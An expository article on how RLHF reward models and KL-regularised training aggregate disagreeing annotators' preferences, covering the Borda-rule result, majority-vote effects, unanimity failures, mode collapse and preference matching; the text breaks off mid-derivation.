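# What happens when the preferences of different groups of annotators are combined into one language model

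## How many people's ratings are turned into one model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which teaches it to write fluently but not to answer questions. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how it responds to people. For much of this training, companies pay people, known as annotators, to judge which responses are better, and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

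Annotators often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged every pair of responses, and found that the annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples. Developers still usually train one model for everyone, and combining the ratings can give that model habits that none of the groups wanted.

The number of people involved can be quite small. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose method it later used for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the training aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to human values in any wider sense.

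### One prompt, start to finish

In one prompt from the data that Zhang and colleagues examined, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response works through a numbered list of considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators disagreed about which was better.

Developers first train the model to imitate example answers, so that it can produce responses for annotators to compare. The model at this stage, before preference training, is called the base policy and written π₀ below. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The developers draw two responses from the base policy, and an annotator picks one. The two responses and their label make a preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues gathered comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

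Next comes the reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced, so that it takes a prompt x and a response y and puts out one number, r(x, y). To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If one response scores 1 point higher, the formula predicts that it will get 73% of choices, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions.

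Training then adjusts the scores until they fit the labels as well as possible. With y⁺ for the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the other, it minimises the logistic loss, summed over all the preference pairs:

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected response higher, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's. In an invented example, 100 people judge the necklace pair and 70 prefer the short answer. Each of those 70 labels pushes up the gap between the scores (the short answer's minus the other's), and each of the other 30 pushes it down. If nothing else constrains the scores, the gap settles at ln(70/30), about 0.85, where the formula returns 70%.

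In the last stage the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective, in the form that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give it, is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

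The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the new model than under the base policy. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgment, and without it the language model will learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

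The number β is the optimisation strength, so a larger β makes training push harder towards high scores. Engineering texts can use β the opposite way. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), β multiplies the KL term, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

Three other methods come up constantly in this research.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict example answers word by word, without using comparisons. It produces the model that RLHF starts from, but SFT alone can also teach the model a group's opinions, since whoever provides the examples decides what is in them.

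Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, so that it favours y⁺ over y⁻ more than the base policy did. It has the same objective as RLHF, because the best policy under that objective implies a score gap of (1/β) · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))], and DPO substitutes this expression into the logistic loss.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that can be used for the last stage of RLHF. The model answers one prompt several times, and training moves it towards the answers that score above the batch's average and away from those that score below it. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from them. The "group" in the name is this batch of answers, not a group of people.

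Developers of the leading models now run many rounds of such methods and use other AI systems to produce some of the preference labels. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the feedback for the latest models still comes from people.

### The score has no place for the annotator

The reward function r(x, y) takes the prompt and the response as inputs, but not the identity of the person who gave the label. The 70/30 split over the necklace could come from 70 people who always want brevity and 30 who always want detail, or from 100 people who would each pick the short answer seven times in ten. The logistic loss depends only on the counts, so both populations produce the same reward gap of 0.85 and the same final model.

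The standard assumption is that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state it explicitly in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book. The assumption is sensible when a question has a right answer. In their running example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check. An annotator who preferred the first presumably missed something, and enough further labels would outweigh the mistake. A common refinement gives each annotator a personal choice sharpness η, which multiplies the score gap between responses, so that careful annotators count for more, but everyone still shares a single reward function r. Such a model can only represent a person who consistently wants the opposite of what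 the majority wants as careless, or as someone who chooses backwards.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which discards the labels of the 30 people who wanted detail. Without the vote, those labels still count. Given unlimited data and no constraints on the scores, the fitted reward model ranks responses by the Borda rule, meaning by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues conclude that fitting a reward model to people who really disagree is a way of aggregating their preferences, a kind of election, whether or not the developers think of it as one.

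How much this matters depends on why people disagree. Sometimes they hold different values. One prompt in Zhang and colleagues' data asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response lists some while the other rejects the idea. Sometimes people interpret the task differently. "Pretend you are a postgresql server" can mean "describe yourself as a database" or "behave like one", and the data includes a reasonable response to each reading. The disagreement about the necklace comes from different tastes in style. Sometimes an annotator overlooks a false statement.

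Different causes of disagreement among annotators call for different remedies. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines and can be reduced with better guidelines, from signal, which comes from annotators' own beliefs and experience and should be kept. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn. But error can also be systematic, since unclear instructions can split people along group lines, and the label alone does not show what caused a disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which records annotators' reading as well as their choices, describes it as difficult to tell whether a given disagreement reflects differing opinions, low confidence or uneven work. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements by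 hand and attributed most of them to individual preference and ambiguous prompts, and only a small share to error.

### Whether there is a preference to combine

All of this assumes that a label reflects something the annotator thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it often does not, and that the field has been refining ways to combine preferences without checking that the labels express any. They start from survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse showed in 1964 that many people, when asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that had little relation to each other. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later described a milder case, the constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question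 brings to mind. Equivalent phrases such as "90% survival" and "10% mortality" therefore lead to different choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in AI training data, using two datasets with 100-point ratings. In PRISM, people score model responses, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers looked for pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found that 20% of such pairs were inconsistent in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the exchange was identical word for word. One annotator had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as slips or confusion about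 the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

Those 44 cases are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because the team selected them for being inconsistent. A greeting is also unlikely to reveal a person's values. The PluriHarms results are more troubling for safety training, though part of that evidence comes from only seven pairs of prompts. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help defeating a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another such request.

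Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistencies did not cancel out when many people's ratings were combined. The less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who gives nearly everything a harm rating close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Inattention does not seem to explain all of the inconsistency, which persisted among people who passed attention checks.

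Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one response is plainly better, and they accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract question. They also leave open whether filtering the labels would improve a reward model. Their work still gives a reason to distrust single labels. When a trained model seems not to reflect the view of a minority of 30 in 100, that minority may be 30 people with a settled view, or all 100 people may be wavering. Finding out requires asking the same people twice.

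### What counts as emergent behaviour

The pooled model is trained on all the annotators' data together, and a group model is trained on data from only one group of annotators. Emergent behaviour here means behaviour of the pooled model that is not a proportional mixture of what the groups asked for. Elsewhere in AI research, "emergent" often describes abilities that appear as models get bigger.

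The mixture itself is easy to write down. If group g makes up a share w(g) of the population, and P(y | x, g) is how often that group gives or wants response y to prompt x, then, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, set it out, the population as a whole has

P(y | x) = Σ w(g) · P(y | x, g), summed over the groups

If 70% of annotators belong to a group that always wants the short answer about necklaces, and the rest always want the long one, a proportional model gives the short answer 70% of the time. Proportionality is a standard for comparing models, but it isn't always desirable. If some annotators miss an error, such as the wrong name for the president of South Africa, the model shouldn't repeat that error in proportion to how many missed it.

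One test for emergent behavior is whether the pooled model differs from every group model. A pooled model that always answered the necklace question in 150 words would pass, since neither group produces answers of that length. But the test is loose, because a faithful 70/30 mixture of the two groups would also pass without being emergent.

The second test measures how far the model departs from the mixture, and it comes closest to the definition. A model that gave the short answer 95 times in 100 would favour the majority by more than its share, which is amplification. This test also detects amplification that the first misses, because a pooled model that always gave the short answer would be indistinguishable from the majority's own group model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) quantify the departure using survey questions on which two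 groups have different majority answers. The share of training examples that give the first group's answer is p. After training, they count the questions on which the model sides with each group, n₁ and n₂, and compute the agreement score n₁ / (n₁ + n₂). Amplification is the agreement score minus p when p is above one half, and p minus the agreement score when p is below one half. If 70% of the training examples gave the first group's answer, and the trained model sided with that group on 90% of the questions and with the second group on the rest, amplification would be 0.2. The measure treats each group as if all its members held the majority answer, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

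The third test is whether the model follows a rule that no annotator endorsed. For example, if every annotator prefers responses that agree with their own politics, the rule "agree with whoever is talking" fits all their labels, even though none of them asked for a model that follows it. This test is the hardest to apply because preference labels record which response someone chose, not which general rule they would endorse, so researchers have to find that out another way.

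### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem holds in every case that meets its assumptions, but real systems may not meet them. The Borda result, for instance, assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, and no real reward model meets either condition. Simulations relax some of these assumptions. Because researchers invent the annotators, they know exactly what the annotators want, and non-attitudes aren't a concern. But the findings apply to real people only to the extent that real people resemble the invented annotators.

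Controlled training experiments are the best evidence about causes. Liu and colleagues built 11 versions of a training set, varying one group's share of the opinions from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They kept the rest of the set-up fixed, so any difference between the resulting models must come from the mixture. Their main models have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and the questions are multiple choice, so the direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over to a commercial chatbot.

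Surveys record what people say they want from a model but don't measure how training changed it. Auditors instead put questions to released models and compare the answers with a population's views. These are the models people actually use, but the records of how they were trained are usually unavailable. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. So although an auditor can show that a model's answers lean away from a population's views, they generally cannot tell whether pooled ratings, the pretraining text or AI-generated feedback caused the lean.

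## Theory: what a single reward score does with disagreement

If annotators' comparisons are treated as votes, reward-model training ranks responses by the Borda rule. This has been proved for an idealised case with a single prompt, unlimited comparisons and unconstrained scores.

### The Borda theorem

Let D be the distribution from which developers draw the responses they compare, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who choose y over z. The Borda score of a response is its average share against a randomly drawn opponent:

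Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D

With unlimited data, the logistic loss becomes an average over all pairs:

L(r) = −E[P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))], with y and z drawn from D

At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to every score is zero. The derivative with respect to r(y) is

D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

so every response that developers sometimes draw must satisfy

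E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E[P(y ≻ z)] = Borda(y)

The left side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for y, and the right side is y's actual average win rate among annotators. So training matches each response's average, but it usually can't match the win rate in every pair. Ten responses, for example, form 45 pairs but have only ten scores.

The last step is to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Let f(t) = E[σ(t − r(z))], the predicted average win rate of a response with reward t. This function is the same for all responses, and it rises with t because σ does. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

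Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did in 1957. They all assumed that one set of true scores had produced the results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restates the theorem for RLHF without that assumption. It allows the labels to depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. It also allows a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists even when some comparisons are unanimous.

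The result also holds for DPO. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough data, DPO increases a response's probability relative to the base policy more when the response has a higher Borda score.

### How a compromise beats the majority's favourite

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each response to each of the others.

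| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A is the first choice of most annotators and beats each rival 60 to 40, yet B has the highest Borda score. Solving the equations above gives rewards of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. With these rewards, the model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A to B. Collecting more labels wouldn't correct this error, since the theorem assumes unlimited data.

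B leads only because everyone ranks it above C, while 40% rank A below C. A polarising response that most people like best can therefore lose to a broadly acceptable one. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards bland options.

The winner can be an option that hardly anyone feels strongly about. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the same values with long and short swapped. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one, but the medium one has the highest Borda score. It wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons if annotators choose with Bradley-Terry noise, and two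 thirds if they always pick the summary they value more.

Whether the compromise is a bad outcome depends on how much people care. In the A, B, C example, the 40% might find A intolerable, and then B could well be the better answer to give everyone. But Borda can also favor an option over one that has a higher average value and that a majority prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is worth 10 points to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, the second is worth 3 points to 90% and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 points to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the option with the higher average, but Borda still ranks the second option first.

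They also prove that, under mild conditions, the Borda order matches the order of average value if people's valuations of each response vary around its average in the same way, independently from one response to the next. The two orders can differ when some responses divide people more than others do, as answers to political or moral questions probably will.

### The result depends on which responses were sampled

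No annotator ranks C first, but if the developers had never sampled it, A would have won by 0.6 to 0.4 with the same annotator preferences. If C makes up a share c of the sampled responses, A's Borda score minus B's is 0.1 − 0.5c (counting a response drawn against itself as a tie). The winner therefore switches from A to B when C's share rises above a fifth.

The tipping point can be much lower. Shirali and colleagues constructed a case with two equally large groups in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They then tested for the same effect on 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They used the published answers to estimate how much respondents valued each option, and computed the Borda ranking under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and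 the top option for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking.

One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With uniform sampling, the option Borda ranked first was only the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. These are survey options rather than chatbot responses, and the valuations depend on an assumed model of choice. In four questions out of five, no change in sampling altered the ranking. Still, the surveys show that the effect can occur with real people's preferences.

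Language models make uneven sampling likely, because they tend to produce many versions of the same few answers. Suppose that developers add three paraphrases of B to the pool, and that annotators split evenly between any two versions of B. A's score stays at 0.6. Each version of B now ties with three extra opponents, so its score falls from 0.7 to 0.58 and A wins.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward fitting has this weakness in general. Standard fitting fails the paper's requirement that adding a near-duplicate should barely change the scores of existing responses, and that the duplicate should score about the same as its original. In the paper's experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than a version that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. Developers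 can easily delete exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to remove because someone has to decide how similar is too similar.

### Taking a majority vote first

If developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, A's 60% share against B in the example becomes 100%. The theorem still applies, but every share is now 0 or 1, so a response's average share is the fraction of majority contests it wins. Ranking responses by this fraction is called the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first whether or not C is in the pool.

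The vote removes this compromise, but it treats a 51% majority exactly like a unanimous one. It also can't settle every case. Most people may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even when each individual's preferences are consistent. Each response then wins one contest, and all three tie. The vote looks like data cleaning, but it replaces one voting rule with another, which can produce a different winner.

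### How a shared fit can overrule everyone

In the theorem, each response's score can be set independently of the others. Real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters, which lets them score responses that nobody has compared. The Borda rule guarantees that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. This property is called unanimity or Pareto optimality, and sharing parameters can break it.

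*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that linear reward models can violate unanimity, even if every annotator supplies a complete ranking. A linear model scores each response by a weighted sum of a fixed list of numerical features. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top.

Their construction needs only two features. In a numerical example, 60% of annotators value both features equally, while the other 40% want as little of the first as possible and don't care about the second. Three responses, A, B and C, have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks them in that order and the minority in reverse, so every comparison splits 60 to 40, and the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. Going from C to B adds one unit of each feature, while going from B to A adds one unit of the first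 feature only. These steps can raise the score equally only if the second feature has no weight, and the fitted weights are about 0.27 and 0.

We now add a near-copy of each response, with the copy of the third at (−0.01, 0.02). Everyone prefers this copy to its original, because the majority gains more from the second feature than it loses on the first, and the minority prefers less of the first. But the copies hardly change the best-fitting weights, so the score still depends almost entirely on the first feature, and the copy scores lower than the original.

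To rank the copy correctly, the second feature's weight would have to be more than half the first's. That would worsen the fit on all the comparisons between responses that differ a lot, and improve it only very slightly on one comparison between nearly identical responses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. When annotators disagree, any large score gap that fits one group's labels adds to the loss on the other's. Comparisons that are common, or that involve large differences in features, have the most influence on how the fit allocates these gaps.

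A linear model gives the same order to every pair of responses that differs in the same direction, so a mistake about two nearly identical responses also affects pairs that are further apart. For example, a new response at (−1, 2) would also score below the one at (0, 0), although both groups would clearly prefer the new response.

Taking a majority vote first doesn't help, because Ge and colleagues proved that no rule using only the majority's verdict on each pair can guarantee unanimity with a linear reward. A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help either. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width of two or more, and bounded parameters. Their counterexamples use more responses as the model becomes more flexible, with d(d + 1) + 2 responses for a polynomial of degree d. They conjecture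 that the result also holds for transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

Whether a linear model respects unanimity also depends on the data. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that it does if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, the compared responses always differ by the same amount, and at least two annotators want different things. Covering the directions evenly is not enough by itself.

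Large groups rarely agree unanimously, which limits how often this failure could matter for pooled human ratings. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher score. With human annotators, unanimity is better seen as a minimum standard that every common voting rule meets when it can rank the options freely.

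### What comparisons leave out

A label records which response someone prefers, but not how much they care. If annotators always choose the response they value more, the Borda rule counts only where each person ranks a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The comparisons therefore favour leaving it out, even though the information could decide whether a minority of users can afford college.

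A statistical correction can't recover the missing information from pooled labels. Suppose annotators choose with Bradley-Terry noise and each has a personal value gap g between two responses. The share who choose the first response is the average of σ(ηg), where η is the choice sharpness. If everyone is indifferent, g = 0 and the share is σ(0) = 50%. If half the population has ηg = 5 and the other half has ηg = −5, the share is (0.993 + 0.007)/2, also 50%. Even an unlimited number of labels, one from each anonymous annotator, would look the same in both cases.

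In that example, the two responses have equal average value in either population, so someone who cares only about the average might not mind. Siththaranjan and colleagues give another pair of populations in which the averages differ. One option is worth 0 to everyone. The alternative is worth 3 to half of one population and −1 to the rest, so it is better on average. In the other population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it is worse. The comparisons split evenly in both populations, so any method that uses only comparisons must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Shirali and colleagues extended the impossibility to any continuous model of how people choose.

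Pooled comparisons can even fail to distinguish a compromise from a polarising answer. Suppose half the annotators in one population rank answers short, medium, long, and the other half rank them long, medium, short, so medium is everyone's second choice. In a second population, half rank them medium, short, long and half rank them long, short, medium, so medium is the favourite of one half and the last choice of the other. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, and all the Borda scores are equal. Under the Borda rule, a polarising response therefore loses to a compromise only when its average position is worse.

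A second label from the same person distinguishes these two populations. If each annotator compares medium with short and then medium with long, nobody in the population where medium is the compromise chooses it both times. In the other population, half the annotators choose it both times and half never do.

Asking the same person to make the same comparison twice also helps. An indifferent person who chooses at random gives the same answer both times in half of cases, while people with ηg = 5 or −5 do so about 99% of the time. Shirali and colleagues use these paired labels to estimate how much the value gap varies between people, which standard estimation methods cannot do from anonymous single labels. Halpern and colleagues report that, in linear models and under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences in the population.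 They also mention other sources of information, such as which of three responses people pick as the best, or how long they take to decide.

But a second label measures how consistent an annotator is, which is not quite the same as how much they care. The formula contains only the product ηg, so a careful annotator with a mild preference looks the same as a careless one with a strong preference. Annotators may also remember their first answer, or have no settled view to report. The method also requires developers to record which labels came from the same person.

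### How far the theorems apply to real models

The Borda theorem assumes that developers know how the whole population would judge every pair of responses to a prompt. In practice a prompt may have only two responses and one label, so no third response like C can change the result for that prompt. A compromise could still plausibly arise if the reward model learned across thousands of prompts that, say, medium-length answers seldom lose, and applied this to new prompts, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would.

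Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the prediction in a simulation with a single numerical feature, where the learned scores closely followed Borda and departed from average value. They then trained reward models based on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Anthropic's comparison data. Annotators had judged one part of the data for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, so the criterion served as the hidden context. However, most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, which made it possible to infer the criterion from the prompt. To remove this clue, they had to use GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Real prompts may often contain similar clues about who is asking or what they want, and where they do, a single reward model can avoid averaging over people who disagree.

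After the relabelling, the model trained on both criteria preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. The figure was 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness labels. The combined model's figure is roughly halfway between the other two, which shows that pooling blends the criteria but doesn't establish that the blending follows the Borda rule.

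An experiment by Shirali and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. They relabelled the same Anthropic data as if it came from three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained reward models based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. A model trained in the standard way agreed with the users' average valuation on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on, which in theory recovers the average exactly, raised this to 93.9%. Pooling therefore accounted for about four percentage points of error in this set-up, and the remaining six came from ordinary limits of training. The gap could be larger or smaller for preferences more complex than text length.

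The idealisations weaken some results more than others. If unlimited single comparisons from anonymous annotators can't reveal how strongly people feel, a small sample of them certainly can't. The unanimity failure also persists with complete data, but the proof shows only that bad cases exist, not how often they occur. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and offer them as a way of comparing methods. The idealisations weaken the Borda theorem most, because it needs both perfect data and a perfectly flexible model.

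## Theory: how training against the score magnifies a majority

A reward model only scores responses. How often the finished language model gives each response depends on the last stage of RLHF, which can make the model give one response almost every time even if it scores only modestly higher than the others.

### From a score to a probability

The last stage maximises the average score minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt, the best possible policy has an exact formula, which Halpern and colleagues give in this form:

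π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective shows why this policy is the best:

E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀) = (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

The log Z term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

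Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first of two responses. The fitted score gap is ln(60/40), about 0.41. Training against the score multiplies the base policy's odds of giving the first response over the second by 1.5^β. The table shows how often the trained model gives the first response.

| Base policy's probability | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
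| 90% | 93% | 99% | 99.8% |

Only an even base policy with a β of 1 reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split. With a β of 0.5, an even base policy would give the majority's favourite 55%, which understates the majority. If the base policy strongly favours the other response, the majority's favourite can still be less likely at a β of 5. Whether the model collapses onto the majority's favourite therefore depends on both β and the base policy.

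Developers usually train strongly against the score, at the equivalent of a β between 10 and 100, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper calculates that at a β of 10, an 80/20 split among annotators becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the model's outputs. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty as of 2026.

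The same arithmetic applies to choices that hardly anyone cares about. If annotators pick between two synonyms almost at random, 51 to 49, a β of 100 makes the model use the slightly more popular word 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this is one reason trained models overuse certain words.

These percentages are for a model trained to the exact optimum, and real training may stop well before that. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores. The formula contains only the product β · r, so doubling every score and halving β gives the same model.

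With more than two responses, training can also magnify a response that isn't the majority's favourite. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, B gets the highest score although 60% of annotators rank A first. If the base policy gives all three responses equal probability, training with a β of 10 makes the model answer B about 95% of the time and A less than 5%.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

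Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the average score, the other half of the objective, and treats the penalty as only counteracting that loss.

The formula supports the second account of where the pressure comes from. Without any penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, so even a 51/49 split among annotators becomes 100/0. A stronger penalty, which means a smaller β, makes the result less extreme by keeping the model closer to the base policy, but the base policy's split may be nothing like the annotators'.

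Slocum and colleagues' own remedy makes this clearer. KL divergence is the difference of two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π(y), which is zero for a model that always gives the same response and largest for one that spreads its answers evenly. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model's responses are ones that the base policy would rarely produce. The ordinary penalty gives both the same weight. If a is the weight on entropy and b the weight on cross-entropy, and a share p of annotators prefer response y to its only rival, the best policy becomes

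π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(b/a) · p^(1/a)

In one example, a base policy gives the majority's favourite answer 90% of the time, and annotators split 60/40. If the entropy weight and the weight on the pull towards fluent text are both 0.1 (equivalent to a β of 10), the trained model gives that answer 99.8% of the time. Raising only the entropy weight to 1 lowers this to 65%. Developers could therefore keep the pull towards fluent text weak without the model giving the majority's favourite almost every time.

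Slocum and colleagues found that the best settings lay between the standard method and exact proportionality, and they don't recommend fully proportional answers. They suggest noise in the labels as one explanation. If some of the 40% made mistakes, exaggerating the majority removes errors, much as a majority vote would.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, coined the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where the trained model almost entirely ignores a minority preference. They argue that this can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so improving the labels or the reward model may not prevent it.

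Their argument focuses on the base policy, where training starts. At a β of 1, the trained model's odds between two responses are the base policy's odds multiplied by the reward model's odds. If the base policy favours one response 99 to 1 and annotators prefer the other 60 to 40, the trained model gives the annotators' choice only 1.5% of the time, so the majority's preference is the one that nearly disappears. If the base policy gives a response zero probability, the trained model will never produce it, however high its score.

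Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsided starting points in Llama 2 7B and the smaller, older open model OPT-1.3B. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The base policy's preference between the two was often close to 0% or 100%, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length explains some of this, since each additional word lowers a response's probability.

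Replacing KL with another measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues consider the f-divergences, a large family of such measures that includes KL. For any of them, wherever the optimum gives every response some probability, it has the form

π(y) = π₀(y) · g(β · (r(y) − c))

where g is an increasing function that depends on the divergence, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For KL, g is the exponential function. Whatever the choice of g, the base policy's probability still multiplies the result, so its bias carries over. The alternatives are worse than KL in one respect: even with an even base policy and a β of 1, only KL reproduces the reward model's preferences in general.

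### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for a replacement for the whole penalty. They wanted a bonus R, depending on the probability of each response, such that maximising E[r(y) + R(π(y))] would give

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z)), summed over all responses z

They call a policy of this form preference matching. With two responses and a 60/40 split, it gives 60/40 whatever the base policy was. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero and requiring this solution leads to a differential equation, π · R″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0. Its solutions are

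R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

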